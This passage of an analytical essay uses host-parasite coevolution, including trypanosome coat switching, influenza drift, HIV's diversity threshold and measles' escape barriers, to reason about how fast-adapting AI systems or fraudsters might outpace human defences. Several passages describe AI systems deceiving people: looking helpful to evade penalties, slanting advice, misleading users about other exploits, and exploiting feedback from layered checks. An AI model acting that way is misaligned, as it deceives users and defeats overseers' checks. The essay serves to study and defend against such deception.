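where β is the partner's net effect on the host and α is the host's ability to discriminate. When α is 0, the host interacts half the time however the partner behaves, and evolution pushes the partner towards taking more and giving less. When α is 2, the host interacts 88% of the time with a partner whose effect is +1 and 12% of the time with one whose effect is −1. Helping can then pay for itself.

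Jäger and colleagues find two stable outcomes. In one, the host discriminates well and the partner helps. In the other, the host hardly discriminates and the partner does harm. The two sides cycle as they approach the harmful outcome. Harm makes the host more discriminating, and the partner becomes less harmful. The host then discriminates less because there is less harm to avoid, and the partner goes back to doing harm. A similar cycle might occur if people checked an AI system's advice carefully after a scandal, then stopped checking because the advice had improved.

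In this model, the relative speed of the two sides changes which starting points lead to which of the two outcomes, but not the outcomes themselves. A speed advantage therefore matters most when the relationship could still go either way. The cost of discriminating can matter more. If it rises past a threshold, a stable, helpful relationship collapses into a harmful one, and lowering it again does not restore the relationship. An AI system that made its mistakes harder to check would raise this cost for people, whether or not it adapted any faster.

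Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, apply the same kind of reasoning to AI. They imagine competing families of AI models. Each running copy either spends part of its resources on helping people or puts everything into making more copies. Occasionally, a failure hits every copy in a family at once. People then help restore copies, and favour the ones that have helped them. Helping people therefore works as insurance, which can benefit a family even if it slows the family's growth in normal times. This works even if the models don't understand people, because it depends only on their different rates of growth.

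If people reward helpful copies only by restoring them after a failure, competition leads at most a share p/c of copies to help people, where p is the chance of a failure in each AI generation and c is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, that share is at most 20%. It falls to zero if people direct their help correctly less than about 86% of the time. Even if people never make a mistake, it falls to zero once AI systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can.

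Lo and Zhao count each cycle of training and deployment as a generation, which gives AI between 25 and 120 generations for each human one. When they study how human behaviour changes, they assume AI adjusts at once to whatever people are currently doing. People therefore move first, as the host does in Damore and Gore's model, but here this need not hurt them. If people reliably reward help, fast-adapting AI systems will quickly become more helpful. The danger is that people who make the effort to tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones can do worse than those who don't, because everyone may share the benefit. If too few people make the effort, AI systems will adapt to its absence too.

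The model includes deception when people try to control AI by penalising bad behaviour. If people can't judge behaviour accurately, weak penalties leave selfish behaviour worthwhile, and very strong ones can make it advantageous to look helpful or evade the checks. Only penalties in between favour real compliance. AI systems that adapt faster would sooner reach whichever of these behaviours benefits them most.

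The figure of 25 to 120 compares the lengths of human and AI generations. Lo and Zhao's human generations last 25 to 30 years, and their AI generations last three months to a year. They treat the habit of rewarding helpful systems as inherited, so the public changes only as some groups grow faster than others. Actual people learn distrust far sooner than that and could easily be the faster side within one AI generation, so the figure shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much faster AI would be at deceiving people.

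## When has blind variation outrun a slower defender in nature?

Parasites and viruses are a useful test of these models because they too vary at random and need no knowledge of their hosts. But the host's immune system learns, by multiplying the cells that recognise a new microbe and making *antibodies*, proteins that each fit a particular shape on a microbe's surface. A useful response takes about a week, which is fast by evolutionary standards but slow compared with a microbe that divides several times a day.

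### Trypanosomes and their stored coats

*Trypanosoma brucei* is a single-celled parasite that tsetse flies spread to people and livestock in sub-Saharan Africa. In people it causes sleeping sickness, which is fatal without treatment. Mugnier, Stebbins and Papavasiliou (2016), in *Masters of Disguise*, explain how it survives in the blood, where antibodies can reach it. Each parasite has a coat made of about ten million copies of a single protein. The host makes antibodies against that protein and usually clears the parasites that carry it within a week of their appearance. By then, a few parasites have switched to a different coat that those antibodies don't fit. These multiply until the host makes antibodies against the new coat too, and the infection continues in waves for months or years.

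The parasites switch spontaneously, without first detecting which coats the host can recognise, although conditions in the host may affect how often they switch. Mugnier and colleagues cite rates of one switch per 100,000 to one per million divisions in laboratory cultures, and up to one per thousand in animals. *Mosaic VSGs and the Scale of Trypanosoma brucei Antigenic Variation* (Hall, Wang and Barry, 2013) gives a higher range, from one per thousand to one per hundred divisions. Even the lowest rate may be enough, because there are so many parasites. In each generation, a million parasites would produce one switched parasite at the lowest of these rates and 10,000 at the highest. According to *Competition among variants is predictable and contributes to the antigenic variation dynamics*, the parasites can divide every six or seven hours, which allows about 25 generations in a week.

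*Genomic determinants of antigen expression hierarchy in African trypanosomes* puts the repertoire at roughly 2,500 coat genes, but most are incomplete or broken. Mugnier and colleagues count only about 400 that work as they are. If the parasites used one coat a week, 400 would last nearly eight years. But they use them up much faster, because up to 100 coats may be in use at once and only about half of the new ones become established.

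The stock of working coats is therefore probably too small for a long infection. *DNA damage drives antigen diversification in Trypanosoma brucei* (Smith, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument, noting that the number of coats in use at one time sometimes exceeds the number of intact genes. The parasites make the extra coats by copying pieces of one coat gene into another, which produces a "mosaic" coat and lets them use fragments of broken genes. Smith and colleagues triggered this by cutting the coat gene that a parasite was using. The parasite repaired the cut with a piece copied from a similar gene elsewhere in its DNA, and some of the resulting coats differed enough from the original to help it evade antibodies. The team found no mosaics when they cut a coat gene with no close relatives, but more than three quarters of the known coat genes have close relatives.

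Mosaics matter mostly later in an infection. When Hall and colleagues followed 11 infected mice for about a month, mosaics made up 6% of the different coat sequences before day 21 and 38% from then on. The parasites could rely on their existing coats at first, and depended more on new combinations as the host learned to recognise those.

There is also direct evidence that a slower defence leads to more variety. Beaver, Keneskhanova and colleagues (2024), in *Tissue spaces are reservoirs of antigenic diversity for Trypanosoma brucei*, found that infected mice cleared the first coat from their blood by day 10, but not from other tissues until at least day 14. Those tissues contained two to four times as many different coats as the blood. They then infected mice that could make only the large antibodies that appear first, which do not easily enter tissues. These mice were slower to clear the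 first coat from both blood and tissues, and by day 14 they had more different coats than normal mice in both places. Old coats thus last longer when the defence is slow, and the surviving parasites have more time to produce new ones.

A large repertoire is less useful if immunity to one variant helps the host recognise the next. The malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* has about 60 genes for a surface protein that it changes in a similar way. Holding and Recker (2015), in *Maintenance of phenotypic diversity within a set of virulence encoding genes*, modelled infections in which immunity to one variant partly protects against others. Each additional variant then prolongs the infection by less than the one before. If this cross-protection is strong, new variants stop prolonging the infection well before the parasite has used them all. A parasite can get round this by switching to a family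 of variants that the immunity doesn't cover.

A scammer with 400 scripts would have the trypanosome's advantage only if learning to reject one script taught people almost nothing about the others. Trypanosomes may have this advantage partly because their dense coat shields the surface proteins that never change. Most frauds also have a part that never changes, such as a request for money that the victim can't get back. The fraudster can't hide that part because the fraud doesn't work without it, so people can learn to reject every script at once. The comparison works better for a chatbot that slants its advice on many unrelated subjects, because the slants might have nothing in common that a user could learn to spot.

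People would also have to keep what they learn to themselves. A cow that can recognise fifty coats does not protect the rest of the herd, but a person who recognises a scam can warn others, which helps unless each of them is being deceived in a different way.

### Influenza and random copying errors

Influenza has no stock of alternatives and relies on mistakes in copying its genes for variation. Pauly, Procario and Lauring (2017), in *A novel twelve class fluctuation test reveals higher than expected mutation rates*, measured 1.8 errors per 10,000 letters copied in one strain and 2.5 in another, at least six times the highest earlier estimate they cite. Rates like these produce about two new mutations per copy of the genome, according to *Epistatic Interactions within the Influenza A Virus Polymerase Complex Mediate Mutagen Resistance*.

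The same paper reports that the vast majority of mutations do some harm to the virus, and that 30% of single-letter changes are lethal. If mutations occur independently, with an average of two per copy, the chance that a copy has no lethal mutation is e^(−2 × 0.3), or about 55%. Nearly half of all copies therefore can't reproduce, and many of the others reproduce less well. The virus survives these losses because it makes so many copies.

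The few useful changes are enough to keep influenza ahead of human immunity. Bedford, Suchard and colleagues (2014), in *Integrating influenza antigenic dynamics with molecular evolution*, measured how fast the virus changes using laboratory tests of how strongly antibodies against one strain react to another. They placed the strains on a map where the reaction halves with each unit of distance. From 1968 to 2011, A/H3N2, the fastest of the four lineages they studied, moved about 1 unit a year. Antibodies against one year's virus would react about half as strongly to the next year's, and about a thirtieth as strongly to the virus five years later. The slowest lineage, B/Yamagata, took about three years to move one unit.

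A/H3N2 changes little for a while, then jumps. Bedford and colleagues label 14 prominent clusters of similar A/H3N2 viruses between 1968 and 2009, so a new one appeared about every three years. *Genetic and antigenic characterisation of influenza A(H3N2) viruses isolated in Yokohama* attributes the jumps mainly to changes at just seven positions on a surface protein. Other branches of the family tree die out within one to five years, so most variants leave no lasting descendants.

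Rapid mutation is not enough to produce this pattern, since measles also mutates quickly but has not escaped people's immunity in the same way. The virus must also still work after the parts that antibodies recognise have changed.

Human immunity adapts slowly mainly because each person is infected so rarely. According to Bedford and colleagues, people develop long-lasting immunity to a particular strain after catching it, but seasonal influenza infects only 10% to 20% of the population a year. At that rate, an average person catches it once every five to ten years, and A/H3N2 would move five to ten units in that time. A person may therefore still be immune to the strain they last caught but unprepared for the current one.

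Public health organisations can respond sooner. *Insights into the antigenic advancement of influenza A(H3N2) viruses, 2011–2018* describes how laboratories monitor the virus all year and experts meet twice a year to decide whether to update the vaccine. The updated vaccine prepares a person's immune system for the new strain before they catch it, much as a warning prepares people for a scam before they lose money to it.

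An exploit could spread like influenza only if small changes made it unfamiliar without making it less convincing, and if people rarely encountered it. Ordinary scams don't meet the second condition, because most people get far more practice with scams than their immune systems get with influenza. Frauds involving house purchases or inheritances fit better, because someone may face such a decision only once a decade, and the fraud could change completely in between.

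Failed attempts would also set back a blind search on people more than they set back a virus. A copy of the virus that can't reproduce is lost, but a message that fails may make its reader suspicious of the next one. If nearly half of an AI system's attempts were obvious nonsense, people would soon notice something was wrong. To avoid this, the system would have to discard the bad attempts before anybody saw them, which would take a simple model of the target.

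### How many strains can an immune system control?

HIV is the strongest evidence that variety alone can defeat a defence. It infects immune cells called CD4 T cells, which other parts of the immune system depend on. After the first few weeks, the immune system usually holds the virus at a fairly steady level for years, while the virus becomes more diverse and the number of CD4 cells falls. Then control fails, the virus multiplies, and the patient develops AIDS.

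In 1991, Martin Nowak, Robert May and colleagues proposed that the growing number of strains causes this failure. *Modelling the Course of an HIV Infection* (Alizon and Magnus, 2012) calls this "diversity threshold" model one of the most influential and most fiercely debated in its field. In the model, each strain faces one immune response specific to it and another that works against all strains. The virus damages both.

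Let Vᵢ be the amount of strain i, V the total amount of virus, Yᵢ the strength of the specific response to strain i, and Z the strength of the shared response. If we leave out the natural death of immune cells, these change over time as follows:

- Strain i: dVᵢ/dt = Vᵢ(r − k₁Yᵢ − k₂Z)
- Specific response to strain i: dYᵢ/dt = c₁Vᵢ − u₁VYᵢ
- Shared response: dZ/dt = c₂V − u₂VZ

Here r is how fast the virus multiplies. The k's are how well each response kills the virus, the c's are how strongly the virus stimulates each response, and the u's are how quickly the virus destroys each response. Only strain i stimulates the specific response to strain i, but every strain can destroy it.

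We can find the largest number of strains that the immune system can control in three steps:

1. The shared response stops changing when stimulation and damage balance, which gives Z = c₂/u₂.
2. If there are n equally common strains, each makes up 1/n of the virus. The specific response to each then settles at Yᵢ = c₁/(u₁n), so doubling the number of strains halves every specific response.
3. Each strain now grows at the rate r − k₁c₁/(u₁n) − k₂c₂/u₂. The immune system is in control if this is negative, which requires

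n < (k₁c₁/u₁) / (r − k₂c₂/u₂).

The formula applies only if the denominator is positive. If the denominator is negative, the shared response can control the virus by itself. If it is zero, the shared response only just holds the virus level steady, and any specific response will lower it. *Understanding the HIV coreceptor switch from a dynamical perspective* (Kamp, 2009) gives an equivalent condition for a later version of the model.

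Alizon and Magnus use r = 5, k₁ = 5 and k₂ = 4.5, and set every c and u to 1. The threshold is then 5/0.5 = 10 strains. The table gives the growth rate of each strain for these values and for two slightly stronger shared responses.

| Number of strains | k₂ = 4.5 | k₂ = 4.9 | k₂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.50 | −4.90 | −5.00 |
| 5 | −0.50 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| 20 | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
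| 50 | +0.40 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 100 | +0.45 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

Raising k₂ from 4.5 to 4.9 makes the shared response 9% more effective and increases the threshold from 10 strains to 50. At k₂ = 5, the virus cannot escape, however many strains it produces. Close to this point, a small improvement in the shared response matters more than a very large improvement in the virus's ability to produce variants.

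The threshold also depends on the damage that the virus does to the immune system. To see this, suppose that immune cells also die naturally at a rate d, and that the virus damages both responses at the same rate u. As long as the immune system stays in control, the total amount of virus settles at

V = rd / (k₁c₁/n + k₂c₂ − ru).

With the original values, five strains produce 9 times as much virus as one, nine strains produce 81 times as much, and at ten the amount has no limit. If we set u to zero, so that the virus does not damage the defence, an unlimited number of strains produces only about 2.1 times as much virus as one. If we also remove the shared response, the amount of virus grows in proportion to the number of strains. More strains produce more virus in all three cases, but in this model the defence collapses only if the virus damages it.

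Kamp's version also suggests why the end could come quickly. New strains appear more often when there is more virus, and more strains allow more virus to survive. The infection therefore adds strains faster and faster as it approaches the threshold.

Alizon and Magnus report three main criticisms of the 1991 model. It does not explain clearly how new strains arise, and to predict when AIDS begins, researchers have to assume that new strains appear at regular intervals. Its predictions also change enormously with the starting amounts of virus and immune cells. The calculation above avoids this problem only by assuming that the immune responses have already reached equilibrium. Finally, the changes in diversity that the model predicts do not match those seen in patients.

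Alizon and Magnus consider the last criticism the weakest, because the model counts strains by the immune responses they provoke, and two genetically different viruses may provoke the same response. They describe a later study of six infected people that found no association between the speed of CD4 cell loss and any particular trend in genetic diversity. Nowak and colleagues replied that it was unclear how much of the genetic variation made a difference to the immune system. This defence makes the model hard to test, since researchers would have to count the separate immune responses in a patient. The model also assumes that the body has a specific response ready for every strain that might arise. As of 2012, Alizon and Magnus still considered it an open question whether the virus's evolution causes AIDS or results from the disease's progress.

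Unlike most deceivers, HIV attacks the defence itself. Someone who loses money to a scam usually becomes more careful, not less able to recognise other scams. For the threshold to apply to people, each exploit would have to weaken their defences against all the others, and general distrust would have to be too weak to protect them alone. The first condition could hold where many people rely on a few investigators. If thousands of different deceptions, or false reports of deception, used up the investigators' time, each one would make the others harder to catch. A campaign to discredit journalists or fact-checkers could have a similar effect. An AI system that people used to check suspicious messages would be even better placed to weaken their defences, because it could mislead them about every other exploit.

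### Past and future parasites in a Belgian pond

None of these cases shows the two sides changing together over many years. Biologists rarely have samples of both from the past, but Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues found them in the mud of a pond at Heverlee in Belgium (*Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, 2007). The pond contains the water flea *Daphnia magna*, a small crustacean, and the bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa*, which infects the water flea and stops it reproducing. Both leave dormant forms that sink into the mud and can survive for decades.

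The researchers took two cores from the mud and cut them into slices 2 centimetres thick, each covering about two to four years. The slices were up to 39 years old. They hatched water fleas from the eggs in each slice, and recovered the parasites by exposing other water fleas to the mud. Then they exposed the water fleas from each slice to parasites from the same slice, the older slice below and the newer slice above.

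Parasites from the same period infected 65% of the water fleas on average, compared with 55% for parasites from an earlier period and 57% for parasites from a later one. The parasites had adapted to the water fleas around them, then lost some of that advantage as the water fleas changed. Yet parasites from recent layers infected the water fleas of their own time no better than parasites from old layers had infected theirs. This fits the fluctuating mode of Red Queen dynamics, in which common types rise and fall in cycles.

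The evidence is not very strong. The overall effect of the time difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.05). It was clearer in the first experiment, which used three parasite samples from each slice, and did not appear in the second, which used one. Decaestecker and colleagues suspect that differences between individual parasites hid the effect in the second experiment.

The thickness of the mud slices also affects the result. In a computer model of the contest, parasites from the near future were the most infectious because they had had time to adapt to the current hosts. But each slice may contain 10 to 20 generations of water fleas. When the researchers averaged the model's results over a similar number of generations, parasites from the same period as the hosts were the most infectious, as in the experiment. With even more averaging, the differences disappeared. A study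 of deception that compared success rates only once a year could likewise miss a contest that changed every month.

People and deceivers would follow the same pattern only if people lost old defences as they acquired new ones, and deceivers likewise lost old exploits. People do forget, but a computer can easily store every exploit it has ever used, while the parasites in the pond had to evolve their old forms again.

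The pond parasites became steadily more harmful without becoming more likely to infect. More recent parasites produced more spores in each water flea they infected, and those water fleas had fewer young. If the same happened with deception, the share of people who fell for it could stay level for years while each victim lost more.

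## When has the slower side held its ground in nature?

The measles vaccine still descends from a virus that researchers grew in 1954 from an 11-year-old patient, David Edmonston. *Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus* (Clark and Sinn, 2026) reports that two doses give 97% protection and that nobody has found a strain that escapes the vaccine. Measles ought to be able to escape immunity as influenza does, because it makes errors at a similarly high rate when it copies its genes and has circulated among people for centuries.

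The coronavirus behind COVID-19 is the opposite case. Greaney, Welsh and Bloom (2021) recall in *Co-dominant neutralizing epitopes make anti-measles immunity resistant to viral evolution* that some people expected it to remain stable because it corrects some of its copying errors and so mutates more slowly than other viruses of its kind. It evolved to evade antibodies anyway. How fast a pathogen produces variants evidently doesn't alone determine whether it will escape immunity.

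### Why measles has to change in five places

The measles virus has two kinds of protein on its surface. The H protein attaches the virus to a cell, and the F protein fuses it with the cell. Antibodies can stop the virus by binding to either protein.

Muñoz-Alía, Nace and colleagues (2021), in *Serotypic evolution of measles virus is constrained by multiple co-dominant B cell epitopes*, tested how much of H the virus could disguise before immunity failed. They exposed measles to antibodies that each recognised a single site on H and collected the surviving mutants, which gave them mutations that hid each of eight sites. They then built these mutations into a weakened strain, one site at a time and in combination, and mixed the altered viruses with serum, the part of the blood that contains antibodies.

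Serum antibodies against H remained effective until the virus had lost at least five sites. Even then, antibodies against F could stop it, so only changes to both proteins made a large difference. In influenza, by contrast, a single mutation can make serum ten times less effective, because most of the useful antibodies bind to one or a few sites.

In their summary, Muñoz-Alía and colleagues go further, saying that serum still worked well against viruses that kept even one of the sites. This is hard to reconcile with a threshold of five. The type of serum may explain the difference, since the threshold applies only to antibodies against H. The number of sites also depends on how researchers divide the surface. Clark and Sinn count seven on H. The Scientist's *Potent human antibodies neutralize measles virus* describes a study in which antibodies from one vaccinated person bound to four major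 sites on H and five on F.

The strongest claims warrant some caution. The team called an earlier version of the paper *Pathogenic measles viruses cannot evolve to bypass vaccine-induced neutralizing antibodies* (2020), and chose a milder title for publication. Two of the four researchers are inventors on a patent application for the virus they built, and one of them founded the company Vyriad and holds shares in it. But no strain has escaped the vaccine in decades of use, which is independent evidence for the main conclusion.

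It is far more than five times as hard for the virus to acquire five mutations together as to acquire one. Suppose that each site requires one particular mutation, which appears in one copy out of 10,000, the highest rate that Clark and Sinn give. If each mutation helped the virus as soon as it appeared, selection would preserve it until the next one arose, and the virus would collect all five in about 50,000 copies. If the mutations help only when all five are present, a single copy must acquire them together, which happens about once in 10²⁰ copies. The virus could also collect them one by one through luck, but Greaney and colleagues note that the combinations seriously harm it, so selection tends to remove them before all five accumulate.

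A blind search has the same difficulty wherever partial success brings no benefit. Suppose a fraudulent payment request must pass five separate checks, and one variant in 100 would pass each check. If the fraudster learns only that a request failed, they need about ten billion attempts to pass all five. If the bank explains which check each request failed, they can solve the checks one at a time in about 500 attempts. A helpful error message can therefore undo most of the protection that several checks provide. A model of the target would be most useful to a deceiver when there are no partial successes to learn from, because it could predict what would pass all five checks.

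### Can the virus afford to change?

A rival explanation is that measles mutates often enough but few of its mutants survive. Beaty and Lee (2016) argue for this in *Constraints on the Genetic and Antigenic Variability of Measles Virus*. In the laboratory, measles makes between 1.8 and 90 errors per million letters copied, which is normal for this type of virus. But in the field it accumulates only four or five changes per 10,000 letters a year, less than a third of the rate for influenza A or HIV, presumably because most of the mutants die out.

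One known constraint is that the measles genome works properly only if its length is a multiple of six letters. This rules out most mutations that add or remove letters, but still allows one letter to be swapped for another. Such swaps are enough for influenza to escape, so the length rule can't be the whole explanation.

The virus's surface is also more flexible than this explanation suggests. *Epitope Dampening Monotypic Measles Virus Hemagglutinin Glycoprotein Results in Resistance to Cocktail of Monoclonal Antibodies* describes a virus that resisted antibodies against four sites on H at once. The researchers shielded two of the sites with sugar molecules and let the virus evolve changes at the other two. *Mutations in the H, F, or M Proteins Can Facilitate Resistance of Measles Virus* (Kweder, Ainouze and colleagues, 2014) reports laboratory variants that escaped even human serum, with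 several mutations each in H, F and a third protein, M.

*Antigenic drift defines a new D4 subgenotype of measles virus* (2017) describes a similar case outside the laboratory. A natural branch of the virus, D4.2, lacks features associated with half of the known antibody sites, and serum pooled from 60 to 80 North American donors tended to work slightly less well against it. If those are half of the same eight sites, D4.2 was one site short of the threshold. But it did not take over. Clark and Sinn report that the number of measles genotypes in circulation fell from 18 in 2003 to two since 2021, and D4 is not one of them.

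The virus seems unable to escape because the changes it would still need are the most damaging ones. Some antibody sites overlap the parts of H that bind to cells. When Muñoz-Alía and colleagues altered enough sites to escape serum, the virus could no longer bind to one or both of its receptors, one on immune cells and the other in the airways. Clark and Sinn describe experiments in which other researchers gave monkeys viruses with these defects. Monkeys given a virus that could not use the airway receptor became ill but did not shed it, while those given a virus that could not use the immune-cell receptor showed no visible illness.

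The two explanations therefore support each other. Measles can change several of the sites that antibodies bind to, but they bind to so many that escaping them would also mean changing parts the virus cannot do without. Either protection alone might have failed. If antibodies bound to only one flexible site, one mutation would be enough to escape them, and if every site were flexible, the virus might gradually have changed them all.

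Most scams depend on a request for money, which plays a similar part. A check on the request itself, such as a delay on large transfers to new accounts, is therefore harder to evade than a check on wording. An AI system that is only trying to get people to approve a plan or hold an opinion has more freedom, because it may not need any particular request.

### Does the virus need to change?

Escape is also worth little to a virus that can find plenty of people without immunity. Frank and Bush (2007), in *Barriers to antigenic escape by pathogens*, argue that this may be why measles, which spreads mainly among children, has not changed. They consider a rare variant that can infect people who are immune to the common type but is worse at spreading. The variant gains ground if

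γS₁ / (S₀ + γS₁) > cost,

where S₁ is the share of people who are immune to the common type only, S₀ is the share who have never had either, and γ is how easily the first group catches a new infection compared with the second. The cost is the fraction of its ability to spread that the variant gave up in order to escape.

Suppose that 90% of people are immune to the common type and 10% have never been infected. If both groups mix equally (γ = 1), the variant can become more common even if it spreads up to 90% less well. That limit falls to 47% if the disease circulates mostly among young children, so that γ is 0.1, and to 8% if γ is 0.01. Frank and Bush warn that the pattern does not establish the cause. Measles might fail to change because it infects children, or it might infect mainly children because it cannot change and everyone else is immune.

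Measles is a fixed exploit, in the terms used here. It survives by infecting people without immunity, about 90% of whom catch it when exposed. An old scam can also keep working on teenagers with their first bank account, long after most adults have learned to ignore it. The slower side can hold its ground in the sense that people who have learned stay safe, but newcomers are still just as easy to fool.

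Partial immunity is riskier than either extreme if the attacker can change. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of pathogen immune-escape* (Nielsen, Saad-Roy and colleagues, 2025), the simplest case is a population in which everyone has already met the virus, and immunity blocks a fraction σ of repeat infections but none by a new variant. The rate at which escape variants appear and establish themselves is then proportional to

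σ(1 − 1/(R₀(1 − σ))),

where R₀ is the number of people that one case would infect if nobody were immune. The first factor is the chance that a new variant survives, which grows with immunity because the variant faces less competition from the old type. The second is the share of people infected, which shrinks.

With R₀ = 2.5, the risk is highest when immunity blocks about 37% of repeat infections. It is about a quarter lower at 20% and at 50%. At 60% it is zero, because the old type dies out and no longer produces variants. This may explain why D4.2 was most common in countries with intermediate vaccine coverage, though the countries could differ in other ways.

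A half-suspicious public could similarly help a blind search. The search needs some rejections to push it to change its messages, and enough successes to copy. People who accept everything or reject everything provide only one of these, so a public that is slowly becoming wary might be in the most danger partway through.

### Contests over many traits

Measles might be a special case, but *Coevolution in multidimensional trait space favours escape from parasites and pathogens* (Gilman, Nuismer and Jhwueng, 2012) gives a more general reason why a slow breeder can survive fast enemies. Most earlier models followed one trait on each side, as the game between scammers and the public did. Gilman and colleagues used equations and computer simulations to study encounters decided by several traits.

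Their model covers two kinds of trait. In the first, the attacker's trait needs to exceed the victim's, as when a weevil needs a snout long enough to pierce a camellia fruit's wall. In the second, the attacker's trait needs to match the victim's, as when a moth has to lay its eggs while a plant is in flower. In both cases, victims were more likely to escape when there were more traits.

The simpler reason is that an attacker has to overcome every defence, so a victim needs only one to work. In *Escaping Parasites and Pathogens* (2012), a NIMBioS press release about the work, Gilman gives the example of a predator that has to find, catch and subdue its prey, which survives if the predator fails at any stage. In the single-trait game, an unlimited advantage in speed let scammers win 91.6% of the time. If they had to win eight such games at once, and the results were independent, they would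 succeed only about half the time (0.916⁸ ≈ 0.50).

The second reason is that the number of traits affects how quickly victims can evolve. When attackers need to exceed their victims, selection causes victims with one strong defence to tend to have another weak one, which makes it hard to improve both. In simulations where the traits were otherwise unrelated, the correlation between defences was −0.81 with two defences, −0.26 with four and −0.09 with eight, so victims with more defences could improve several together.

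When attackers need to match their victims, unusual victims survive more often, which keeps the victims varied. With one trait, victims had about twice as much genetic variation as attackers, and with eight traits almost seven times as much. Selection works faster on a more varied population, so extra traits partly make up for slow breeding.

An experiment with a fungus that infects cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic microbes, also suggests that varied hosts are harder to adapt to. *Adaptation of a Chytrid Parasite to Its Cyanobacterial Host Is Hampered by Host Intraspecific Diversity* reports that within 200 days the fungus became better at spreading when it lived on a single new host strain, but not when it lived on a mixture of strains that made different sets of chemicals. Infections became more intense in both settings, so variety did not prevent all adaptation.

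The result reverses if the attacker needs only one way in. When people could guard only one of ten channels, extra channels helped scammers, because they needed to succeed on only one unguarded channel. A deception that must look genuine, survive a phone call to a trusted number and get past a second employee is a contest over many traits in Gilman's sense. But a chatbot that can mislead someone about their diet, their pension or their friends has many separate ways in, and defending one does not protect the others.

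The checks also have to be separate in practice. Someone who has taken over a customer's phone number may defeat both a call back to the bank and a code sent by text message. Five reviewers who rely on the same AI summary of a plan are closer to one check than to five.

### Does the faster breeder usually win?

Field studies should be able to test whether breeding faster gives parasites an advantage. The usual method is to compare how well parasites infect local hosts and hosts from elsewhere. Parasites that infect local hosts better have adapted to them and kept up with any changes. If the hosts are ahead, parasites should infect local hosts less well than hosts from elsewhere.

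*A synthesis of experimental work on parasite local adaptation* (Greischar and Koskella, 2007) combined 54 studies of 57 pairs of hosts and parasites. Theory predicted that parasites would do better on their local hosts if they migrated more than those hosts, reproduced more often or did more harm. Parasites that migrated more than their hosts did show local adaptation significantly more often than those that migrated relatively little. The review's summary reports no such result for generation time, so it does not support the idea that reproducing faster gives one side the advantage.

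Later reviews reach similar conclusions. Poulin and Forbes (2012) name the movement of genes between populations as the main factor such reviews have linked to local adaptation. Lively (2018) writes that parasites are commonly adapted to their local hosts but that results are somewhat mixed.

Movement between populations probably matters because a small population soon runs short of useful variants, and newcomers bring more. A deceiver might likewise gain more from copying tricks that worked elsewhere than from inventing its own.

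Parasites can adapt to their hosts rapidly. *Environmental variation causes different (co) evolutionary routes to the same adaptive destination* reports that after a single epidemic, parasites in 20 pond populations had become better at infecting local hosts but worse at infecting related hosts they had never met. A fast-adapting AI system may likewise get better against familiar targets and worse against everyone else, unless it keeps its old variants.

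The rough-skinned newts and garter snakes of western North America, the earlier example of escalation, also show one side winning outright. Some newts carry enough poison to kill 10 to 20 people. In *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008) compared the poison of 383 newts with the resistance of snakes in 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. They estimated how much eating a local newt would slow a local snake. They called a place mismatched if every such meal would leave the snake with more than 85% of its normal speed, or every one with less than 15%.

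Ten of the 28 places were mismatched, and the snakes were ahead in all ten. In six, the newts had little or no poison and neither species seems to have joined the arms race. In the other four, the newts were moderately to highly poisonous, but the snakes had become so resistant that the poison made no difference.

This contradicts the life-dinner principle, which predicts that prey should stay ahead because they have more to lose. The principle may not apply when the prey is deadly, since the snake also risks its life. Hanifin and colleagues also point to how large an effect a single genetic change can have. In at least one of the four places, a change to one building block of one protein produced the snakes' extreme resistance. A population can get far ahead with one such change, even if it produces new variants slowly.

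The survey did not compare how fast the two species breed, so it doesn't show whether speed mattered. The Molecular Ecologist's *Population genetics takes the "co" out of snake-newt coevolution (maybe)* (2019) discusses a later preprint on the genetics of newt populations and suggests that the pair may not be a textbook example of coevolution. If differences in the newts' poison mostly reflect their ancestry, the snakes may have adapted to the newts without the newts adapting to them.

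Where the snakes' resistance has outpaced the newts' poison, slightly more poisonous newts survive no better than others, so selection no longer makes the poison stronger. A very convincing forgery could have the same effect on people. If a cloned voice fools careful listeners as often as careless ones, people have no reason to learn to listen more carefully. They would need a different defence, such as calling the person back.

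### A fast learner inside a slow breeder

The measles virus has several antibody targets and few workable variants, but that would not have saved anyone if people had to evolve antibodies over generations. People are protected because the vertebrate immune system adapts far faster than vertebrates breed.

This part is the adaptive immune system, and it works by trial and error:

1. Before any infection, the body makes a huge variety of immune cells by joining pieces of genes at random. Each cell recognises a different shape. The body removes many of the cells that would attack its own tissue.
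2. When a microbe arrives, the few cells that happen to fit it multiply.
3. Some of these cells make antibodies. Their antibody genes mutate as they divide, and the cells whose antibodies bind more tightly multiply further.
4. After the infection, some of the successful cells survive as memory and respond faster the next time.

The body can defend itself against a microbe without a model of it. Both sides search by trial and error, but the body loses almost nothing when an antibody fails, whereas a virus that fails is lost. The body also gets a clear signal from each trial, because an antibody either binds or does not.

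Immune memory can last a lifetime. Clark and Sinn report that when measles reached the Faroe Islands in 1846, people who had caught it in the previous outbreak, in 1781, were still immune. They note that genetic material from the virus remains in the body for weeks or months after the infectious virus has gone. Researchers suspect that this prolonged exposure helps produce the lasting protection.

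Slow human evolution still helps defend against parasites by keeping people genetically different from each other. Ebert and Fields (2020) report that researchers have attributed the extraordinary diversity of certain immune genes to coevolution with parasites. A microbe that has adapted to one person may therefore be less well adapted to the next.

People have rough counterparts to each part of this system. A warning multiplies a successful defence, as when one employee's report of a phishing email protects the whole company. An automated filter resembles an antibody because it can block a known type of message before anyone reads it. Institutions can act as memory. A bank may keep a delay on large transfers for decades after its customers have forgotten the frauds that led to it. Unlike immune systems, people can also pass a specific lesson to strangers within minutes.

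The comparison fails in several ways, most of which favour the deceiver. The body can detect a virus by its shape, even before the virus does any harm. A slanted answer from a chatbot may look exactly like an honest one, and if nobody discovers the deception, people have no warning to spread or remember. The body also prepares its defences before it meets a microbe, while warnings usually come only after someone has been deceived. Organisations can narrow this gap by inventing scams and checking whether their filters catch them.

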